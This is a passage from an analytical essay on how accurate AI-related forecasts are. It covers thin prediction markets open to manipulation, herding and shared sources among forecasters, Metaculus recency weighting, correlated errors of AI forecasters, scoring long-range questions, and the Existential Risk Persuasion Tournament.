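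Insiders may make a forecast more accurate, but they probably also make it easier to mislead people. Exchanges have courted people with inside information as a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. If traders know that OpenAI employees sometimes bet on release dates, they have good reason to follow a sudden jump in the price. However, a manipulator who opens a new account and places one large bet looks much like an employee with inside information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the more traders learn from the price, the longer the effect of manipulation lasts.

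No case seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026 of someone distorting the price of an AI forecast to mislead its readers. That isn't very reassuring, because a one-dollar bet meant to move the price looks like any other small bet. The best-documented bets made to move AI forecasts are Rasooly and Rozzi's. They bet on about two-thirds of the markets in their sample. If that share held for the AI markets, they bet on around 70 of the 103.

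### Changing the outcome or faking the activity

In some AI markets, a trader could change the result instead of the price. Many markets on which AI model is best resolve according to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that, in a simulation without protections against automated voting, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings, though the real site may be harder to attack.

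In most markets with so few traders, the potential winnings would hardly justify rigging the outcome. Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets, lists one from May 2026 on whether a model called Muse Spark would lead the Arena ranking. It had 21 traders and a total volume of $274. But a company that wanted to lead the ranking would have reasons to cheat besides winning a bet, and any market that relied on the ranking would pay out based on the rigged result.

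Traders can also make a thin market look busy. In wash trading, one person or group buys and sells between its own accounts, which creates volume without real risk. The volume then overstates how much money real opponents have staked, and several accounts may belong to one person. Researchers at Columbia University developed algorithms to find such trades on Polymarket, but stressed that their results were estimates (Fortune, 2025).

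### Motives, and traders who mean it

People might distort AI forecasts for several reasons. An investor in an AI company might want its odds of a high valuation to look higher before a funding round. Campaigners for or against regulation might want to make a catastrophe look more or less likely, much as Yglesias feared that coal companies would bet on climate policy. Someone could also lose a little money on a small market to influence a larger one. In 1916, newspapers reported a similar accusation that a financier was manipulating the presidential odds to move the prices of other assets. Some people would do it for fun, since it costs so little.

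It is uncertain whether any of them try to manipulate the price, but it can be just as wrong if nobody does. Suppose an honest trader has 1,000 units of Manifold's play money, worth about $10 in early 2024, and is 90% sure of an outcome priced at 50%. In a market with the reserves from the first example, and with the attitude to risk that Rasooly and Rozzi assume in their simulations, this trader would spend 606 units and stop when the price reached 72%. A manipulator aiming for 72% would make the same trade.

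The honest trader may be right, in which case the new price is better than the old one. But a trader who is wrong and won't reconsider will see Yes shares as cheap when others push the price back to 60%, and will buy more until the money runs out, just as a manipulator would. In a poll of 27 people, that trader would have one vote and could barely move the median, whereas in a market of 27 traders, the others have to notice the error, be confident enough to bet against it, and have enough money to push the price back.

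## How far a few forecasters copy one another or share sources

A poll counts each forecaster equally, but five forecasts carry less information than five independent ones if the forecasters copied each other or all relied on the same report. The effective number of forecasters, which measures this loss, is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the actual pool's.

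It follows from the error formula. Without shared bias, the expected squared error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N for the average of N forecasts and σ²/M for the average of M independent ones. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, five people count as 5/2.2, or 2.3.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
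| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 produce a better average forecast than an unlimited crowd whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. So it matters why forecasters' errors are correlated and whether that correlation can be reduced.

### Copying, shared sources and shared circles

Forecasters who can see the current aggregate may move towards it. Suppose five people answer in turn, and each gives half the weight to the average so far and half to their own independent information. The first person's information then gets 49% of the weight in the final average and the fifth person's gets 10%, so the five are worth only 3.2 independent forecasters. With thirty people, the first person's information would still get about a fifth of the weight. Hiding the aggregate until each person has answered prevents this.

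Hiding the aggregate doesn't help if forecasters all rely on the same data or methods. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that research teams submitted to the US government's COVID-19 forecasting hub between 2020 and 2022. It found that the models fell into a few families, and that the errors of models in the same family often had a correlation above 0.95. Combining the models reduced the error by 34%. It would have fallen by 97% if the models had been independent and unbiased.

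People from the same circle may also make the same mistakes because they share assumptions, even if they read different things. Suppose the correlation between two people's errors is 0.5 if they come from the same circle and 0.1 if they don't. Thirty people from a single circle are then worth 1.9 independent forecasters, fewer than the 2.5 you get from five people if three come from one circle and two from another.

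### Looking for copying on Metaculus

The analyst who collected 626 resolved Metaculus questions also looked for herding. Forecasts did not bunch around the displayed median as the pool grew, which they should have done if newcomers mostly repeated it. The middle half of the forecasts spanned 19 percentage points with two forecasters, 22 with four and 21 with thirty-two. The median also kept moving, by 11.6 points on average between the second forecaster and the fourth, and by 7.4 points between the sixteenth and the thirty-second.

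This is good evidence against the worst case, in which the first few people set the number and everybody else repeats it, but weaker evidence against milder copying. If a quarter of forecasters copied the median at every stage, the spread would be too narrow throughout but wouldn't shrink, and the analyst acknowledged that the test could miss this. News that arrives while a question is open also pushes new forecasts away from old ones, which could hide some bunching. The figure for two forecasters is hard to interpret because the "middle half" of two numbers depends on how it is calculated.

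The test can't detect whether forecasters share sources or belong to the same circles. If they all read the same misleading article before the question opens, they will disagree about as much at the end as at the start.

There are some direct signs of copying. One Metaculus user found that people forecast the exact median unusually often, even after allowing for their strong preference for multiples of five. An analysis in the Metaculus Journal found that people's forecasts tended to get closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. That could be copying, but forecasters who improve should also move closer to a good aggregate.

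Critics said Metaculus's old points system let lazy forecasters collect points by staying near the median. Metaculus now calls those points obsolete and uses other scores, including a peer score that compares each forecaster with the rest. Copying can still raise a forecaster's score. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the one at the median, 60%, earns 8 peer points a day if the event happens. By the same formula, that forecaster would earn about zero if it didn't, so matching the median in this example can gain points without losing any.

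A forecaster who copies the median adds no information but can still affect the median's accuracy. The Metaculus Journal analysis recalculated the community prediction without each forecaster in turn. More than 90% of individual contributions changed its Brier score by less than 2%, but a forecast equal to the current median sometimes changed the score by more than 10%, apparently because it makes the median slower to move when other forecasters bring new information.

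### What happens when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested copying in the laboratory in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each student six factual questions, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either the group's average, everybody's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

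When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider.

The questions were unusual in that most guesses were too low and a few were enormous. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, and the median first guess was 130, but the plain average was 2,644. Students who saw the average therefore saw a number inflated by a few wild guesses.

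Later work disputes the general lesson. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the earlier results with a mathematical model and argues that influence is neither good nor bad in itself, because its effect depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from four experiments with 2,885 people. When first estimates included extreme outliers, groups did better if a few members had more influence, because following an ordinary member keeps someone else's huge error from distorting the average. Equal influence worked better when outliers were rare. A pool that publishes a median already has most of that protection against outliers, so it probably has less to gain from giving a few people more influence.

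Discussion can also help by giving accurate people more influence. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports that when clinicians exchanged assessments, the more accurate ones changed theirs less, which moved the others closer to the truth. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes experiments in which exchange improved the group's average as long as everybody had the same number of connections. Clinicians' cases often have a known answer, but forecasters of superintelligence have never seen a comparable forecast resolve, so those who won't change their forecasts may be stubborn rather than accurate.

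### Better individuals, worse averages

The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2019) persuaded the site to hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others.

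The users who could see other forecasts were individually more accurate, but their average was worse. The blind average was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. An identity explains how both can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people say 80 and 130. Their average is 105. If the first person sees the 130 and moves up to 100, that person is now exactly right, but the average rises to 115 because there is no longer a low guess to offset the high one.

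Hiding users' forecasts from one another had a modest effect. The blind average won 62 of 103 comparisons. If hiding forecasts made no difference, it would win at least that many about one time in forty. In a pilot with 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts after seeing everyone else's. The blind average beat the revised average ten times and lost twice, but the gains and losses each totaled 3.2 cents per share.

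The results convinced Estimize to start hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change. Other things may also have changed, but Da and Huang found an improvement when they compared the same companies and pools of similar size. The improvement was smaller for pools with more than 30 forecasts.

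The experiment also shows that copying is hard to detect from the spread of forecasts. Forecasts varied only 11% less among users who could see the others' forecasts than among those who couldn't. On Metaculus, a similar effect would narrow a 21-point range for the middle half of forecasts by about two points, which the herding test could easily miss. As a partial precaution, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

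Da and Huang found that users relied less on their own information after seeing forecasts from influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else. When the influential users were too optimistic, the final average tended to stay too optimistic.

### How recency weighting shrinks a pool

An aggregate can also depend mostly on some of its forecasters, because some forecasts get more weight than others. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. As a rule of thumb, if a question has N forecasters, about √N new forecasts are enough to change the community prediction substantially.

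One Metaculus question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, will arrive had 298 forecasters. By the rule of thumb, 17 or 18 new forecasts could shift the median. Almost that many arrived in one week, and the median moved from 2043 to 2039. Under the weighting formula, the newest of 298 forecasts gets about 3% of the weight, nine times an equal share, and the newest 18 together get about 43%.

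| Forecasters | Share of the newest forecast | Equally weighted forecasts that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 7.5 |
| 30 | 11% | 16 |
| 298 | 3% | 63 |

The last column treats the community prediction as a weighted average with independent errors, so it is only approximate for a median. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 298 forecasters would be equivalent to 3.3 independent ones with equal weights and 3.2 with Metaculus's weights, so favoring fresher forecasts loses little. A bigger danger is that people who update in the same week often react to the same news. Their errors may then be much more strongly correlated than those of the whole pool, and the most recent updaters have the most weight.

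By default, Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it. That limit is one week for a question open for ten weeks, and two years for an AI question open from 2026 to 2046.

### Shared evidence about AI timelines

People who forecast when AI will reach some level of ability have little evidence to work from. Much of it comes from METR, which estimates AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Many forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons, and the AI Futures Project's model builds on it.

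Suppose five people think AI will transform research once its time horizon grows from one working day to one working year, which takes about eight doublings. If they all assume the horizon doubles every four months, each will forecast 32 months. If it actually doubles every seven months, the answer is 56 months, and all five are two years too early. They may still disagree about other things, such as how much the last step matters, which would make their forecasts look reasonably diverse despite the shared error.

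Timeline forecasters also treat each other's opinions as evidence. One writer advised readers who couldn't form their own view on AGI to change their minds based mainly on how many other people agreed. That is sensible for one reader, but if many people do it and then publish a date, the next reader will count them as additional support even though they added no evidence.

Organisations can also rely on one another's estimates. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November 2026 because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Sentinel's forecasters also gave an earlier date that month than they had in April. A reader who treats the two changes as independent confirmation may be counting METR's estimate twice. It would help if forecasters published both the date they believe and the date they would give without considering other people's opinions.

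Samotsvety had recruited some members through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. In 2022 it gave a separate aggregate for its five forecasters from outside the movement, to reduce concerns about in-group bias. The five saw less risk of AI takeover, but they gave transformative AI an 86% chance of arriving by 2100, compared with 81% for all eleven forecasters. Their disagreement seems to have been about the danger of advanced AI, where one would expect the movement's influence to matter most.

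The separate aggregate only partly solves the problem. Several of the five had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. Most of the group had also read the same long report on AI risk, and members discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Even after these meetings, individual estimates of takeover risk ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

### Adding AI systems to the pool

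Adding AI systems is a cheap way to enlarge a small pool of forecasters. In July 2026, ForecastBench announced that several of these systems were forecasting about as well as superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. How much such systems add to a pool depends on how accurate they are and on whether they make the same errors as the other forecasters.

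Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models came from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual correlation between people at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1.3.

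The true gap between the models and humans is probably smaller. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the probability and the outcome, 1 or 0, so two perfect forecasters who both gave a 50% chance to an event that happened would both be off by 50 points. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects luck that any forecasters would share. The human figures also come from research by Mannes and colleagues on other kinds of question. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions as the models, which scored 0.16 to 0.18. If luck accounts for 0.084 of each model's score, the remaining errors still have a correlation of about 0.5. Some of that may come from the set-up, since the models had only the question and its background, without any news.

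These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites research that found that stronger models' errors were more correlated. The more recent systems in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* show a similar pattern, except for Grok 4. The best team of five forecasts combined two from a specially trained model with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but replacing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely substitute for the other. The study was small and gave no error margins, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

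The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that AI forecasters avoided herding when each received different evidence, and that discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model.

The table shows what AI systems might add to five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, if every person and system is equally accurate and has an equal vote. The correlations are illustrative.

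| Added to the five people | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3 |
| One AI system with a correlation of 0.3 with the people | 2.4 |
| One AI system with no correlation with the people | 3.0 |
| Three AI systems, 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with the people | 2.5 |
| Thirty runs of one AI system, 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with the people | 1.3 |

Adding one independent system to a pool of five people would improve it as much as adding sixteen more people of the same kind. Adding thirty runs of one system would make the pool worse than the five people alone, because the runs would outweigh the people's forecasts. Averaging the runs first and counting the average as one forecast avoids this. Different systems can also have hidden overlap. For example, Cassi's forecasts already combine several models, so adding one of those models separately partly counts it twice.

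It is harder to tell how independent AI systems are of people. Spiro found that the Metaculus community's forecasts from before ChatGPT came out tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. That suggests the models learned some human biases from their training data, but the correlation is based on only five topics.

People may also copy the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Community predictions moved towards the models' forecasts over the following months, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it covered a period when few forecasters used such tools. Metaculus excludes AI systems from its community prediction by default,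 but they can still influence it through people who consult them before answering.

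## Whether the evidence carries over to questions that resolve years away or never

Most of the evidence on pool size, thin trading and copying comes from questions that resolved within about a year, but the most quoted AI forecasts are about 2030, 2050 or 2100. Very few forecasts made that far ahead have been scored, and those few are not a fair sample.

### Eight questions at five years

One tally of Metaculus's record shows how quickly the data run out as the time to resolution grows. It gives the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions for the forecasts standing at set times before the questions resolved. The last column is for the aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records.

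| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Record-weighted aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| One month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| Six months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| One year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Three years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Five years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The community prediction scores slightly better three years ahead than one year ahead, but probably only because the rows contain different questions. Questions that stay open for years are somewhat more likely to be about events that don't happen, and a forecaster can score well on those without knowing much. If 16% of the events happened, always forecasting 16% would score 0.134, about the same as the community prediction at three years.

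Five years before questions resolved, the community prediction did worse than always guessing 50%, but eight questions are too few to show much. Luck alone could easily move their average score by 0.08 in either direction. Only one AI question in the tally had a forecast made three years before it resolved, and none had one made five years before.

### Why resolved questions mislead

A question that asks when something will happen resolves only once it has happened. Suppose a pool forecasts the dates of a hundred AI milestones, giving each a median date 15 years away and a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If the pool is well calibrated, about twenty milestones will have arrived after five years, all of them at least ten years before their median dates. Anyone who scored only those twenty would wrongly conclude that the pool had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Yes-or-no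 questions have a milder form of this problem, because a question such as "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No before 2040 unless the event becomes impossible.

One analyst found this pattern in 41 Metaculus questions about the dates of AI developments. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. The analyst then checked how many of the 41 the community had expected to resolve by that time. The third column below follows from the limits of each range.

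| Chance of resolving by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

The seven resolved questions suggest that the community expected AI to progress too slowly, but the full set weakly suggests the opposite. Of the eleven questions given at least a 25% chance of resolving, between 5.75 and 8.5 would be expected to resolve, and four did. Comments on one other question suggest that it perhaps should have counted too, which would nearly remove the shortfall. The study predates the rapid progress of recent years, so it is better evidence about method than about which way forecasters err today.

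Some questions stay unresolved long after their deadlines. The person who had written many of the unresolved AI questions told the analyst that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later that had not happened. Older forecasts from books and reports are even harder to use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* notes that many are too vague to judge whether they came true.

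### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock (not the Tetlock who studied liquidity on TradeSports) collected forecasts that are now old enough to check. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, along with questions about border changes and secessions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

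| Subject and horizon | Always forecasting the base rate | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rates are calculated from what happened, which nobody could have known beforehand, so they are harder to beat than they look. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still had half the base rate's error at 25 years. On border disputes, specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone's advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at ten years to roughly an eighth at 25.

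Tetlock and colleagues also drew random crowds of up to eight people and averaged their forecasts. Larger crowds usually did better, with diminishing returns, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more complex method, designed to combine people's private information, beat a plain average at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better at 25. They argue that this is because disagreement about the distant future is mostly noise, which averaging removes. So the rule that the first few extra forecasters help most seems to hold over decades, at least on these questions.

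Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose easy questions, about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit that this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, attributes the good results to a mix of easy questions and gifted forecasters. Also, only three countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on how they rated those three.

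A forecaster who knows which countries have reactors and hostile neighbours can rank Pakistan above Iceland as likely to build nuclear weapons without predicting a date. The arrival of superintelligence is a single event, so forecasters have no list of similar cases to rank. AI has also changed much faster than most countries' borders.

The old forecasts also reveal a habit that many forecasters share. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

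1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 41%

Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula requires. That could be right if they expected the danger to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues think they were probably anchored on their first answer. If everyone in a pool anchors this way when forecasting a risk "by 2100", their forecasts will share a bias.

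### Why long-dated prices stay wrong

Markets have an extra problem with long-range questions, even when every trader is honest and well informed. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI milestone arrives within five years, and it costs 90 cents. A trader who is certain of the milestone would make 10 cents by buying. But 90 cents invested elsewhere at 5% a year would grow to $1.15, so the trader does better by not buying, which leaves the price uncorrected.

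Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give a rule for when a trader will bet on a contract that pays later. Let p be the price and let b be what a dollar earning interest would grow to by the time the contract pays. Over five years at 5%, b is 1.05^5, or about 1.276. A trader who cares only about expected profit buys if they think the probability of the event is above p × b, bets against it if they think the probability that it won't happen is above (1 − p) × b, and otherwise stays out.

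| Price | Traders who stay out believe the chance is between |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0% and 13% |
| 20 cents | 0% and 26% |
| 50 cents | 36% and 64% |
| 80 cents | 74% and 100% |
| 90 cents | 87% and 100% |

At 20 cents, nobody has a reason to bet against the event, even if they know it is impossible. They would have to pay 80 cents for a contract that returns $1 in five years, while the same 80 cents in a bank would grow to $1.02. Betting against an impossible event becomes profitable only when the price is above about 22 cents, and betting on a certain one only when it is below about 78 cents. A 15% price on a disaster years away may therefore be no evidence that anyone thinks the chance is above 1%. This assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end. Someone who expects the price to correct next month could profit by selling then, but in a thin market there may be nobody to buy.

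At less extreme prices, the cost of waiting pushes prices towards 50%. Page and Clemen tested this on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened about 87% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 11% and 93%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained, and trading volume did not significantly affect it.

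Two details limit how far these results apply to AI markets. The longest-running market in the data lasted 649 days, so applying the results to a five-year contract is an extrapolation. And people traded at prices where, under the rule, nobody should, sometimes with more than a year to go. Page and Clemen suggest that those traders may enjoy gambling or want to use the price to send a message to others. Their model doesn't explain why prices very close to 0 or 100 still looked fairly well calibrated.

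Paying interest on the money in open positions should reduce the bias. Intrade did so for balances above $20,000, but the bias remained, perhaps because good traders expected to earn far more than the bank rate by betting repeatedly. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar reward on some long-dated markets in 2025, both at about 4% a year at first. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere and the exchange pays 4%, the limits over five years widen from 22 and 78 cents to about 5 and 95. A price of 10% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the market pays interest. Interest makes no difference for questions about extinction, since the winners can't collect.

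### A 25% risk and a 2% risk

In 2022, Samotsvety's eleven forecasters put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, about ten times the Metaculus community's 2% to 2.5%. The organiser removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, so the 25% came from nine people. After the same trimming, the separate 14% estimate for the five members from outside effective altruism came from only three.

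Membership of the movement explains part of the gap. Leaving out the committed members lowers the group's forecast from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 14% (about 1 to 6), which roughly halves the odds. But Metaculus's odds were 13 to 16 times lower than the full group's, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

The definitions probably matter more. Samotsvety forecast a takeover by misaligned AI, while the Metaculus figure came from questions that define a catastrophe by the share of humanity killed. An AI could take control without killing most people. The share chosen can also change a forecast greatly. In a tournament later that year, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction by then.

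Scoring incentives could also help explain Metaculus's low number, but their effect seems weak. People joke that nobody can lose points by underestimating extinction, but few people forecast events in 2100 for the points, and a takeover might leave survivors who could still lose them.

The two remaining reasons, both stressed by the organiser, are that most Metaculus users had not studied the subject and that nobody had selected them for their forecasting records. If those were the main causes, people with strong records who spent months on the question should give a high number.

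### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock also works, ran such a test from June to October 2022. It put 169 superforecasters and experts in teams and paid them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes, compared with the superforecasters' 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, and after months of argument few people had changed their minds.

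Superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38%, far below Samotsvety's estimate even allowing for the difference between extinction and takeover. They had excellent records and had worked on the question for far longer than a casual Metaculus user, so effort and selection by record don't reliably lead to a high estimate. The choice of people seems to matter more. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about the subject.

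Some of the tournament's AI figures came from very few people, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. Only five AI experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that human-level AI existed, and their median was 46%. Five also gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same growth question in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5%. The superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The survey offered no rewards and involved no discussion, so pool size may not explain the whole drop among the experts, but a reader who saw only the 25% could not have known that a larger group would give a much lower figure.

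The form of the question can have an even larger effect. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. One of the institute's employees expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it in the tournament.

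### Does near-term accuracy identify the right view of risk?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters saw more or less danger. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on each long-run risk were all close to zero.

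This doesn't prove that skill is useless for long-run risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their records give little basis for choosing between the two groups' views. A record of 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, and the typical participant failed to beat a simple extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of beating the extrapolation. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

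A longer record might not settle the matter either. In 1997, Tetlock's forecasters also gave probabilities of nuclear war. The proliferation specialists put it at 11% by 2022 and the others at 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same forecast for 2097, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between them. A single rare disaster can also reverse a ranking that took decades to build. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

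### Asking what other people will say

If a question will resolve too late or never, an organiser can score forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose one such method, reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Each person predicts another group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get, and the other group has the same incentive. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best prediction of the other group's median is their own best estimate of the truth. This gives them a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can resolve.

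Such scores are available quickly and avoid some of the luck in outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* presents this as an advantage over scoring by results. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen gets a poor Brier score even if 70% was the right probability, but does well when compared with a good crowd that also said 70%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such measures among the ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

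Reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize a bias that both groups share, and a forecaster who knows the consensus is wrong will score better by repeating it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it isn't clear whether that holds at longer range. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower risks of catastrophe and extinction. That is a reason to lower one's estimate only if people who understand other forecasters better also tend to understand the danger better.

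Answers to such questions are also easy to misread, as a dispute in late 2025 showed. The institute gave LEAP, its panel of AI experts, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

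Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An expert who had the same view of her colleagues and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. Her answer matches her belief if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, but otherwise the two can differ widely.

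One of the institute's researchers defended the design because a question about the panel will have a clear answer in 2030, so the institute can reward accuracy. The researcher added that even an expert who would call any outcome rapid can provide useful information by predicting what colleagues will say. The critics replied that a single answer mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel, and suggested asking for the two separately. They also complained that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress, so anyone who expected less had to choose it as the nearest match.

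The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't fix the answers already collected. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had given his own probability of rapid progress instead of the share of panelists he expected to choose that scenario, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

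## How small groups and large panels have done on AI so far

The best-known dates for advanced AI come from groups ranging from three people to nearly three thousand. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake human experts during 2027. The scenario had five authors, and their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates several times. In a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave their own dates and an aggregate from three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Some of the inputs to that aggregate came from only two of the three.

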